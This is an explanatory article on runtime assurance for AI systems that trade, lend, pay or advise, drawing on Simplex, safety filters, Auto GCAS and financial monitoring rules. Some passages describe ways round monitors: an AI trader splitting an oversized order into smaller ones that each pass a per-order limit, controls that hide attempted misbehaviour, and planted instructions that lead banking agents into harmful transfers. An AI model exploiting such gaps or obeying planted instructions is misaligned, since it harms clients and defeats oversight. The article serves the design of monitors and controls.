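# Runtime safety assurance for AI systems that make financial decisions

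## What is runtime safety assurance, and which financial decisions does it cover?

Runtime safety assurance, or runtime assurance, means keeping a system within stated safety limits while it operates, by monitoring it and intervening when needed. It developed in fields such as aviation, where nobody can stop an aircraft in mid-air to look for a fault. In finance, the system is an AI that trades, lends, pays or advises, and it operates under limits on, for example, how much money it may commit, to whom and at what price.

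Most of the work that makes software safe happens before deployment. Developers test the system on examples, a separate team validates it (checks that the model suits its purpose and that its data and assumptions hold up), and someone approves the release. This works well when testers can cover the situations the system will face. A mortgage-interest calculator takes a handful of inputs, and a tester can check its answers against the formula. But nobody can list in advance all the inputs that an AI might receive if it reads news, prices and clients' emails.

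A system can also pass every test and still fail regularly in use. Suppose that testers run *n* independent cases and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* per case, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that makes 50,000 decisions a day would fail about 15 times a day. The live failure rate could be even higher, because the calculation assumes that live cases resemble test cases. Markets change, and fraudsters adapt to defences. A large order also moves the price against the trader who sends it, an effect called market impact, which a replay of old prices cannot reproduce.

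Published tests of AI traders are often weaker still. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems that researchers had tested on past prices, in simulation or in live markets. Most of the recent ones build on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs, and only 50 reported splitting their data in time order, so that a system could not learn from the period it had to predict. A strategy that looks profitable in a test without transaction costs can lose money in real trading. Most of these systems are research prototypes, and a bank's validation team may well be stricter, but a bank's system can also meet cases that its tests did not cover.

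Runtime assurance addresses situations that testing did not cover. Its designers need a way to detect whether the action the system is currently proposing would breach a limit, but they do not have to foresee every situation. This makes coverage narrow, since checking the current action reveals little about actions the system has not yet proposed.

### The parts of a runtime layer

In the vocabulary of the field, the AI is the primary controller: the capable but not fully trusted component whose proposals need checking. The monitor compares the system's state and its proposed actions with the safety envelope, which is the set of states and actions that the firm has declared acceptable. When the monitor rejects a proposal, the fallback takes over, and this is some simpler and better understood behaviour. Monitor, fallback and the rule for intervening together make up the runtime layer. (The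 best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, pairs a sophisticated controller with a plain one that engineers trust.)

For example, a small company might let an AI pay its suppliers within a safety envelope of at most $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per day, and only to payees on an approved list. If the AI proposes paying $7,000 to an approved supplier, the runtime layer can block the payment, so no money leaves. It can also modify the payment, perhaps by reducing it to $5,000, though paying only part of the invoice may not help either party. If the payment goes through anyway, the company can try to reverse it by taking a second action to undo or offset the first. A sensible fallback here is to hold the payment and escalate it, which means passing it to a person, in this case an employee, for a decision before it takes effect.

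The envelope has to cover states as well as single actions. Five payments of $4,500 are each within the single-payment limit, but the fifth brings the day's total to $22,500. A monitor that checked each payment separately would approve all five.

Where the monitor sits matters as much as the rules it checks, because it can block or modify an action only if it sits between the AI and the outside world. A program that reads the payment log overnight can find the same breach, and much useful monitoring works this way, but by then the only remedy left is to reverse the payment.

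### One order, from proposal to settlement

A share order shows how the options narrow as an action proceeds. Suppose an AI managing a fund should buy 20,000 shares at about $50 each but, because of a reasoning error, proposes buying 200,000. The order would be worth about $10 million instead of $1 million.

The order is still only data while it is inside the fund manager's systems. Xia and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent gathers market information, recalls past cases, works out a candidate trade, and passes it to an execution module that turns it into an order under risk limits. A monitor at this last step can block the order, cut it to 20,000 shares or escalate it. None of these does any harm beyond a short delay, and the fund manager knows things that nobody later in the process knows, such as the size of the fund and the purpose of the trade.

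The order then goes to a broker, a firm with access to the exchange. The broker runs pre-trade controls, automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches a market. Typical controls compare the price with recent trades, the size with a maximum, and the client's total exposure with a credit limit. The broker may well let the faulty order through, since $10 million is an ordinary amount for a large client.

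An exchange's computer matches buy orders with sell orders. It can match an order priced to trade at once in well under a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to reconsider. There is more time when an order waits in the queue or the trader's software sends it in slices. The firm or the broker can then use a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. The exchange has its own tools, such as the circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a price move of a set size. A circuit breaker protects the market, and a mistaken order that moves the price only slightly will not trigger it.

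Suppose the kill switch stops trading after the fund has bought 100,000 shares. The fund now owns 80,000 shares too many, worth $4 million. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly absurd prices, but this price was normal and the sellers did nothing wrong, so the trade stands. The fund can return to its intended position only by selling the extra shares, and it doesn't recover any money it loses on the sale. If it sells them for an average of 0.5% less than it paid, it loses $20,000. If the market falls 3% first, it loses $120,000.

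The next step is clearing, in which a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller, works out what each member owes, and demands collateral in case a member fails to pay. Its controls act on the exposure of whole firms and cannot pick out one mistaken order. Settlement is the final exchange of shares for cash, which in the United States normally happens one business day after the trade. That day gives the fund time to discover the error and arrange the money, but not a right to withdraw from the trade.

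### Loans, payments and advice

Other financial decisions follow different clocks. The table sets typical cases side by side; products and national rules vary a good deal.

| Decision | Time until it takes effect | Way back | Who bears the harm | When the harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Under a second, if it matches at once | An opposite trade at the current price | The firm or its clients; other traders if prices jump | Seconds to days |
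| Loan | Minutes to weeks | Easy before the money goes out, hard afterwards | The applicant who is refused or over-indebted; the lender after a default | Months to years |
| Payment | Seconds for an instant transfer | A dispute procedure for cards; often none for instant transfers | The payer, or the bank where it must refund | Hours to weeks |
| Investment advice | When the client acts on it | Correction before the client acts; a sale at the current price later | The client | Often years |

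An instant payment is about as fast as a share order and harder to undo. A fund can sell shares it doesn't want, but a company that has sent money to a fraudster depends on the receiving bank freezing it before the fraudster moves it. Payment safety therefore depends almost entirely on blocking bad payments before they are sent, and a monitor has to be right about the payee as well as the amount.

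A person usually has time to review a single doubtful loan application, but a model's errors can accumulate across many applications. If a lender's model decides 2,000 applications a month and the first informative defaults arrive after a year, it will have made 24,000 decisions before anyone has much evidence on whether they were sound. Refusals provide even less evidence, because the lender never observes how a refused applicant would have repaid. A monitor that examines applications one at a time can miss a fault in the model entirely, because each decision may be within the limits.

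Advice moves no money by itself, but it can lead a client to hold an unsuitable investment for a decade, and a rising market can hide the mistake for most of that time. Its safety limit is also the hardest of the four to write down. A computer can check a rule like "no more than $5,000", but whether an investment suits a client depends on her debts, her plans and how she would take a loss.

### AI that recommends and AI that executes

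The boundary between advice and the other decisions shifts once the adviser can act. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps under limited human direction, using tools such as a database, a price feed or a bank's payment interface. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) gives the examples of agents that move a customer's idle cash into a better-paying account or adjust a portfolio when markets swing. A chatbot that suggested the same transfer would leave the customer to make it. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the British government's website, lists agentic payments among the emerging uses.

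The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, defines four levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest, the AI recommends and a person decides. At the second, the AI prepares an action but a person must approve it. At the third, the AI acts on its own but a person can intervene. At the highest, it acts with no person involved. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the centre asked companies that sell AI to the financial sector for the most advanced level their products allow. Of the 143 companies that answered, 21% chose the lowest level, 29% the second, 26% the third and 24% the highest.

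Those figures describe what vendors offer, and a bank can buy a fully autonomous product and still require approval for every step. The centre's examples of well-defined tasks that suit higher autonomy, watching transactions and sorting alerts, are also fairly modest. The levels of autonomy matter for runtime assurance because they determine what a human check can do. A person who must approve each action can block it before it happens. A person who can only intervene has time to block a loan that takes a day to process, but can only reverse an order that matches in a fraction of a millisecond. If staff accept every recommendation a system makes, the system is in effect executing the decisions itself.

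### How many firms use agents

The most quoted recent figure, that 52% of financial firms report active adoption of agentic AI, comes from the same Cambridge survey. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and firms rated their own progress with different types of AI. "Active adoption" includes every firm at the pilot stage or beyond. Pilots account for 29 of the 52 percentage points, and the other 23 are firms in the two more advanced stages, which the centre labels scaling and transforming. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, describes the 52% as firms "already experimenting" with agentic AI, which is a fairer description than "using" it. Asked which kinds of AI had already been achieved, 30% of respondents included agentic AI.

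The 52% also includes agents used for any purpose, so an agent that writes software counts the same as one that sends payments. In the survey, software development is the financial industry's most mature use of AI.

Participation was voluntary, and the centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Fintechs (young, technology-led financial firms) made up 58% of the sample and reported more adoption than traditional institutions (57% against 45%), which raises the overall figure. The sample also leans towards smaller firms, which lowers it, because firms with fewer than 50 staff reported less adoption than larger ones (47% against 57%). It is therefore hard to say what adoption rate a representative sample would show.

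Results from other surveys vary mostly with the surveys' wording. A 2026 survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the Cambridge study cites, found that 42% of financial institutions were "using or assessing" agentic AI and 21% had agents in production, close to Cambridge's 23%. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure from June 2026, reported by CIO Dive, is much higher. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave the agents some autonomy. Because the samples and definitions differ so much, it seems more cautious to say that between a fifth and a quarter of institutions are beyond the pilot stage, which two of the three surveys support.

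An older British survey dealt more directly with whether people or AI make decisions. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses that firms listed involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The 2024 answers predate most of the current interest in agents, and the two authorities have been working on an update.

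The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives figures for the four decisions in the table, covering AI in general and including pilots. About 54% of firms use AI in credit risk and underwriting. In trading and portfolio work, 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions use it, compared with 34% and 37% in professional financial advice. The closest category to payments is monitoring, at 62% and 41%, which concerns watching payments more than making them. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, reports in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that systematic trading firms and large asset managers adopted machine learning early. It says banks remain more cautious about AI in core financial decisions, partly because they find its outputs hard to explain.

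## How do engineers keep a system safe when they cannot trust its main controller?

Control engineers who use neural networks to steer robots or fly aircraft find them as hard to explain as banks do, but their usual safeguard does not require an explanation. They leave the untrusted controller in charge most of the time and put a runtime layer around it that is simple enough to verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety guarantee then holds for any primary controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. The guarantee still depends on a model of the physical system, working sensors and a sound fallback.

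### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. In its basic form, it repeats the same routine at every control step:

1. The primary controller reads the state of the system and proposes a command.
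2. The monitor uses a model to predict the state that this command would produce.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from the predicted state, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch discards the command and sends the fallback's command instead.
5. The fallback stays in control until the system meets a condition for returning to the primary controller.

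The test in step 3 depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safety envelope. This set is usually smaller than the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still inside the envelope because it has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

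To see how early the switch has to happen, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. The brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, and the monitor runs twice a second. A car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so this one needs 400/16 = 25 metres. The recoverable set is every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* to the obstacle for which *d* ≥ *v*²/16.

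The primary controller has failed to detect the obstacle and keeps commanding a steady speed, which carries the car 10 metres per step. At 60, 50 and 40 metres, the monitor passes the command because the predicted distances (50, 40 and 30 metres) exceed 25 metres. At 30 metres, the predicted distance is 20 metres, so the fallback brakes immediately and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

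A monitor that tested only the current state would pass the command at 30 metres, since 30 is more than 25. Half a second later the car would be 20 metres away, and full braking from there would end in a collision at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). A monitor that waited for a breach of the envelope itself would not brake until impact.

The predictive test keeps the system safe because the system never leaves the recoverable set. It starts in the set, and the monitor passes a command only if the next state is also in the set. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, by definition, keeps the system there.

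A single formula describes the recoverable set for a car on a straight road, but no such formula exists for a jet among mountains. In harder cases like this, engineers can compute a region in advance. This makes the live check fast, but the region is usually much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the monitor interrupts the primary controller more often than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every step and check that the path stays inside the envelope and ends in a known safe state, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Small errors in the model matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

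Simulation lets even an untrusted program propose the escape path, because the monitor checks each path. If a new path fails, the system can follow the last one that passed.

The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the primary controller. If it does so as soon as the state is recoverable, the primary controller may push the system straight back to the point where the fallback must take over, and the two controllers alternate rapidly. Engineers call this chatter, and it can wear out machinery and jolt passengers. One remedy is to make the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. Another is to latch the fallback, so that it keeps control until it has finished a set manoeuvre or a person resets the system.

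### Safety filters

Simplex can be abrupt, because it chooses between only two commands. The car in the example goes from no braking to full braking in a single step. A safety filter instead searches for the permitted command that is closest to the proposed one. In each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

> choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*_proposed)²
>
> subject to *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(current state), with *u* within the equipment's limits

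Here *u* is the command, and *h*, called a barrier function, measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The number γ is above 0 and at most 1, and it sets the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. With γ = 0.2, a step may use at most a fifth of it. After *k* steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start, so it cannot become negative. (Hobbs and colleagues mostly work in continuous time, where the condition limits how fast *h* may fall at any moment.)

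For example, a tank's level must stay below 100 cm. The margin is *h* = 100 − level, and the command is the rise in level over the next minute, so the condition simplifies to a rise of at most γ*h*. Suppose γ is 0.2, the level is 60 cm and the primary controller repeatedly commands a rise of 15 cm a minute.

| Minute | Level (cm) | Margin *h* (cm) | Proposed rise (cm) | Permitted rise (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
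| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 15 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 68.0 | 32.0 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 25.6 | 15 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 15 | 4.1 |

The level gradually approaches 100 cm but never passes it. The filter would not have changed a proposal of 5 cm in the first minute. With γ = 1, it would allow 15 cm, then 15, then 10, filling the tank exactly to the limit. A smaller γ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

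Choosing *h* is difficult. The obvious choice for the car, its distance to the obstacle, fails. At 40 metres, with γ = 0.2, the car may cover at most 8 metres in the next half second. It travels 9 metres even under full braking, so no command satisfies the condition, although the car could still stop in 25 metres. A better margin is the distance that would be left after full braking to a stop, *d* − *v*²/16, which is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set. With this *h*, the filter starts to brake gently when the obstacle appears at 60 metres, at about 2.2 metres per second squared. Simplex would have let the car cruise for another second and a half and then braked at full force.

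Filters suit cases where nobody can inspect the primary controller. The Robotarium is a laboratory of small robots that anyone can program over the internet. Checking each user's code in advance would take its operators too long, so they treat the code as a black box and use a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions. Otherwise, the robots follow the user's code as closely as possible.

### Shielding a system that learns

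Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using numerical rewards. One way to make such a system safer is to subtract points for accidents. The rover that Nesti and colleagues trained to drive along corridors lost 100 points for a collision, gained 300 for reaching the end, and lost one point for every tenth of a second it took. With these rewards, a driving style that crashes in one run out of twenty loses about 20 points per run on average, but it still scores higher than a crash-free style if it finishes three seconds sooner. The researchers did not tune the reward for good driving because they were studying the runtime layer. A larger penalty would help, but it would only discourage accidents, and it is hard to balance against the system's other goals.

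Shielding adds a runtime layer, called a shield, around the learner, which is the primary controller. The learner proposes an action. The shield, which combines the monitor and the fallback, allows the action if it leads to a recoverable state and otherwise substitutes a safe action. When there are only a few possible actions, such as left, right, straight on and stop, the shield can instead remove the unsafe ones and let the learner choose among the rest.

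A shield can work during training as well as in use, which matters when the learner is a real robot that could destroy itself while exploring. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the right way to include a shield in training is an open research question. A learner that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid what the shield prevented, so removing it later seems risky.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

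The best-documented runtime layer in service is probably the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on American fighter aircraft. The pilot is the untrusted primary controller. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. When that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain, the system takes over. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

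In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, though the 98% is the developer's own estimate. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports that test crews recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure during development. This is strong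 evidence, but at 95% confidence the system could still fail in nearly 2 of every 1,000 fly-ups, and pilots chose the situations in which it was tested.

Counting the saves takes some judgement, because nobody can be sure what the pilot would have done next. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counts only one as definite. The 2016 case is much clearer, because the pilot was unconscious. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

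The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots do so and lose all its protection. To find out when a takeover would be a nuisance, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground from many angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so a takeover after that point does not count as a nuisance.

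Because of the same priorities, Auto GCAS is designed not to take over during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

### Rules for aircraft software

Auto GCAS is a military system, and civil aviation needs rules that regulators can apply to many designs. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. Under the November 2021 edition, exactly one source may control the output at any time, the monitor must receive assured data, and the fallback's command must be ready when the switch selects it. The designer also has to deal with timing and instability during the switchover.

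The standard allows for several fallbacks at once, and these can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and also about to enter a forbidden zone. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may enter the zone while avoiding the ground. A single integrated fallback could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more to build.

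NASA's guidance is stricter than the ASTM standard about development checks. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) read the standard as supporting the use of runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through the traditional checks. They recommend keeping those checks even when there is a runtime layer. They argue that the parts can interact in dangerous ways once combined, and that a better primary controller is a second line of defence. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the standard also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Still, a developer who hopes to certify a neural network by adding a monitor would find more support in the ASTM standard than in NASA's guidance.

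Most of NASA's other recommendations concern the runtime layer itself:

- Engineers should verify the monitor as thoroughly as the worst accident it is meant to prevent demands, and at least as thoroughly as the primary controller.
- Conditions that disable the primary controller should not also disable the monitor or the fallback.
- The monitor should confirm that its inputs are valid.
- The fallback should be safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call on it.

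Brat and Pai also suggest that more false alarms may be tolerable when more is at stake. This seems to conflict with Auto GCAS, which pilots would have disabled if it had raised too many false alarms. Perhaps the difference is whether the people in charge can turn the system off. The recommendations are preliminary, and neither they nor the standard is evidence that a particular aircraft is safe.

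### Protection systems in nuclear and process plants

Nuclear and chemical plants have used a simpler version of the same idea for decades. A control system runs the process, and a separate protection system shuts it down if a measurement such as pressure, temperature or neutron flux crosses a threshold. The protection system does not check the control system's commands, so its thresholds must leave enough time for the shutdown to work.

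In many reactors, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core, so the rods drop in if power is lost. Several channels measure each quantity, and the reactor shuts down when, for example, two out of four show that the quantity is outside its safe range. This way, one broken sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself.

Engineers separate a plant's protection system from its control system so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the protection system fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one control failure in 20 also disables the protection, perhaps because both use the same sensor, an accident happens about once in 170 years.

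A backup can fail at the same time as the equipment it backs up, even when the two are separate. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge that staff used had stuck. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but it failed because staff had not understood that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position.

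A system may also need further action to stay safe after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling them. The fallback in such a plant has to include cooling as well as shutdown.

### Simplex with a neural network

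Nesti and colleagues built two machines that, unlike the previous cases, use a neural network as the primary controller. In each, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) separates the network from the monitor, the fallback and the connection to the motors. The network therefore cannot move anything without going through the trusted side. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning that every action has to pass through the check before it can take effect.

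The first machine balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combines two angles and two speeds into an instability index. According to the model, a simple conventional controller is guaranteed to recover the pendulum if the index is below 1. The network has control until the index reaches 1, when the conventional controller takes over. The network regains control only after the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the conventional controller took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

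The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, which left almost no margin. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's commands arrive on time, so either a late command or an unsafe state can trigger the fallback.

To save time, the researchers left out the prediction of the next state, although they acknowledge that the guarantee requires it. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set. They tested points on the edge of that set while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback worked from every point tested. Leaving out the prediction never caused trouble in the experiments. These results are good evidence for the method, but weaker than the proof that Simplex can offer.

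The second machine, a rover about as fast as a jogger, drove a 20-metre corridor course. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second, and the monitor used them to define three zones around the rover. The fallback capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

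The researchers then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never been trained at such speeds. The fallback slowed it near the walls, and it finished without a collision or an emergency stop. The researchers concede that the attack was mild, but it tested the side zones beyond their design. They had made these zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They had reasoned that the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit.

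The paper shows single runs of these tests and gives no failure rate over many repetitions. Three of its seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The paper does show that the architecture works with neural networks on ordinary hardware, but the networks were small, and both tasks had a safety limit that engineers could write down.

### What the guarantees assume

Each method guarantees safety only under certain conditions, and the conditions differ.

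| Method | Model | Sensors | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, region computed in advance | Predicts the next step to within the region's buffer | Measure the whole state in time | Keeps the system inside the region from every point in it |
| Simplex, live simulation | Accurate over the whole escape path | Also locate terrain or obstacles | Reaches a state known to be safe |
| Safety filter | Predicts how each command changes the margin | Measure the margin accurately | A permitted command always exists; a backup is wise in case the filter finds none |
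| Shield | Covers every result an action can have | Identify the state correctly | At least one safe action in every permitted state |
| Plant protection system | Thresholds leave time to shut down | Separate from the control system's | Shutdown leads to a stable state |

If the model is wrong, the runtime layer can work exactly as designed and still fail. Suppose the road in the earlier example is wet and the brakes have half their assumed strength. Simplex still starts to brake at 30 metres, but the car needs 50, so it hits the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second (46 km/h).

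Engineers usually guard against disturbances by building the worst case into the check. Suppose a leaking valve may add up to 2 cm a minute to the tank. The filter then has to permit 2 cm less each minute. When the margin is down to 10 cm, the permitted rise is zero. Beyond that point the controller has to remove water, which is impossible without a drain. If a drain can remove 2 cm a minute, the controller has a permitted command at every level up to the limit. So engineers need to know how large the disturbance can be, and the fallback must be strong enough to counter it. They can often get such a bound from physics, but it is much less clear that they can get one for markets.

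Sensor errors are harder to allow for because they give the monitor wrong information about its surroundings. If an error makes an obstacle look too close, the rover only makes an unnecessary stop, but it can crash if the obstacle looks too far away. The monitors in these experiments could not detect a faulty scanner, and the researchers recommend a separate check for this. Auto GCAS does test its supporting systems, so that a failed navigation unit cannot make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

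A runtime layer also adds parts that can fail and that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

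## How does a monitor recognise an unsafe financial decision in time?

A financial monitor mostly reads messages, whereas the monitors in aircraft and reactors read physical measurements such as height and pressure. The messages include the orders or payments the AI proposes, price quotes, and reports of completed trades. The monitor can compare one proposed action with a limit, test a sequence of messages against a rule, or score how far conditions have moved from those in which the firm validated the AI. These checks catch different problems and differ in speed and in how often they raise false alarms.

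### Limits on a single action

The simplest check just compares the proposed action with a numerical limit, such as "no order above $1 million". It works the same way whatever reasoning led the AI to the order.

Its main weakness is that a large action can arrive in pieces, like the five payments of $4,500 that together broke a daily limit. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests controls on AI traders in a simulated exchange. One control rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading quantity) but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A cap on the total prevents this, as long as it counts orders still waiting to trade. Otherwise the AI could send dozens of orders before the first trade report came back, and each would pass.

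Controls like these also block legitimate business. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, act as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and to sell at the same time. With the controls on, it completed about 15% less two-sided trading. Of the 89 rejected orders, only 9 were rejected by the cap on the total, while 63 were rejected by a cruder rule that limited the trader to quoting at two prices on each side.

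The monitor should record rejected orders as well as completed trades. Without controls, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With controls that reject any order that would match one of the trader's own, it never did, but the controls rejected 16 such orders, which would not appear in a record of completed trades. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue more generally that a control that keeps an agent within its limits also hides the evidence that the agent is misbehaving, so their monitors watch what the agent attempts.

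### Rules about a history of events

Some actions are unsafe only because of what happened before them. Runtime verification checks for this. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* defines it as a monitor deciding whether a trace, an ordered record of the system's states or events, satisfies a logical specification. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some time in the past" to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying how agents built on language models should behave.

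Suppose a fund requires that every order have a quote for the same share less than 500 milliseconds old, and that it leave total exposure at or under $20 million. In temporal logic, the rule is:

> □ [ order(*s*, *v*) → (◆[<500 ms] quote(*s*)) ∧ (*E* + *v* ≤ $20 million) ]

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "requires", the diamond means "at some time in the past 500 milliseconds", and ∧ means "and". Here *s* is the share, *v* is the value of the order, and *E* is the exposure just before the order, including orders still waiting to trade.

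Here is the rule applied to five events in one share, starting from an exposure of $19.90 million:

| Event | Time (ms) | What happens | Age of latest quote (ms) | Exposure if the order goes ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A quote arrives | | | |
| 2 | 200 | Buy order for $50,000 | 200 | $19.95 million | Pass |
| 3 | 650 | Buy order for $50,000 | 650 | $20.00 million | Reject: quote too old |
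| 4 | 700 | A quote arrives | | | |
| 5 | 800 | Buy order for $100,000 | 100 | $20.05 million | Reject: over the limit |

Events 2 and 3 are identical orders, so a check that uses only the order itself could not pass one and reject the other. At event 5 the exposure is still $19.95 million, because the order at event 3 was never sent. The monitor has to track which orders took effect, or its total will soon be wrong.

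For this rule, the monitor needs to store only the time of the latest quote for each share and a running total, so each check is about as fast at the end of the day as at the start.

The running total needs more than the most basic temporal logic, which handles only true and false values and can't add. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes this problem for rates over a rolling window and suggests either a logic with sums or a language for streams of numbers. Finkbeiner, Schmidt and Schwenger use such a language to monitor an automatic insulin pump in *Simplex Architecture Meets RTLola*. One of their rules raises an alarm if the pump gives insulin when blood glucose is too low. Another averages the change in glucose over 30 minutes and raises an alarm if the pump gives insulin during a steep fall. A trading monitor could average an agent's losses or order rate in the same way.

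The evidence that history rules work for AI agents is mixed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested temporal-logic rules on recordings of agents doing office and banking tasks. In some recordings, an instruction planted in text the agent read had made it do something harmful. General rules, such as "every transfer needs an earlier approval", caught 97% of the successful attacks in the banking tasks but also flagged 79% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

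A more specific rule, which flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's account records, did better. Compared with the general rule on transfers, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79% to 70% of attacks. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700 runs by various models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

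The researchers could not test rules like the 500-millisecond one on the three benchmarks they used, because none recorded the time of each event. They wrote their own logs instead. In one, the same data export passes 12 hours after the user's consent and fails 48 hours after it. This shows that the language can express such a rule, but not how often the rule would be right in practice.

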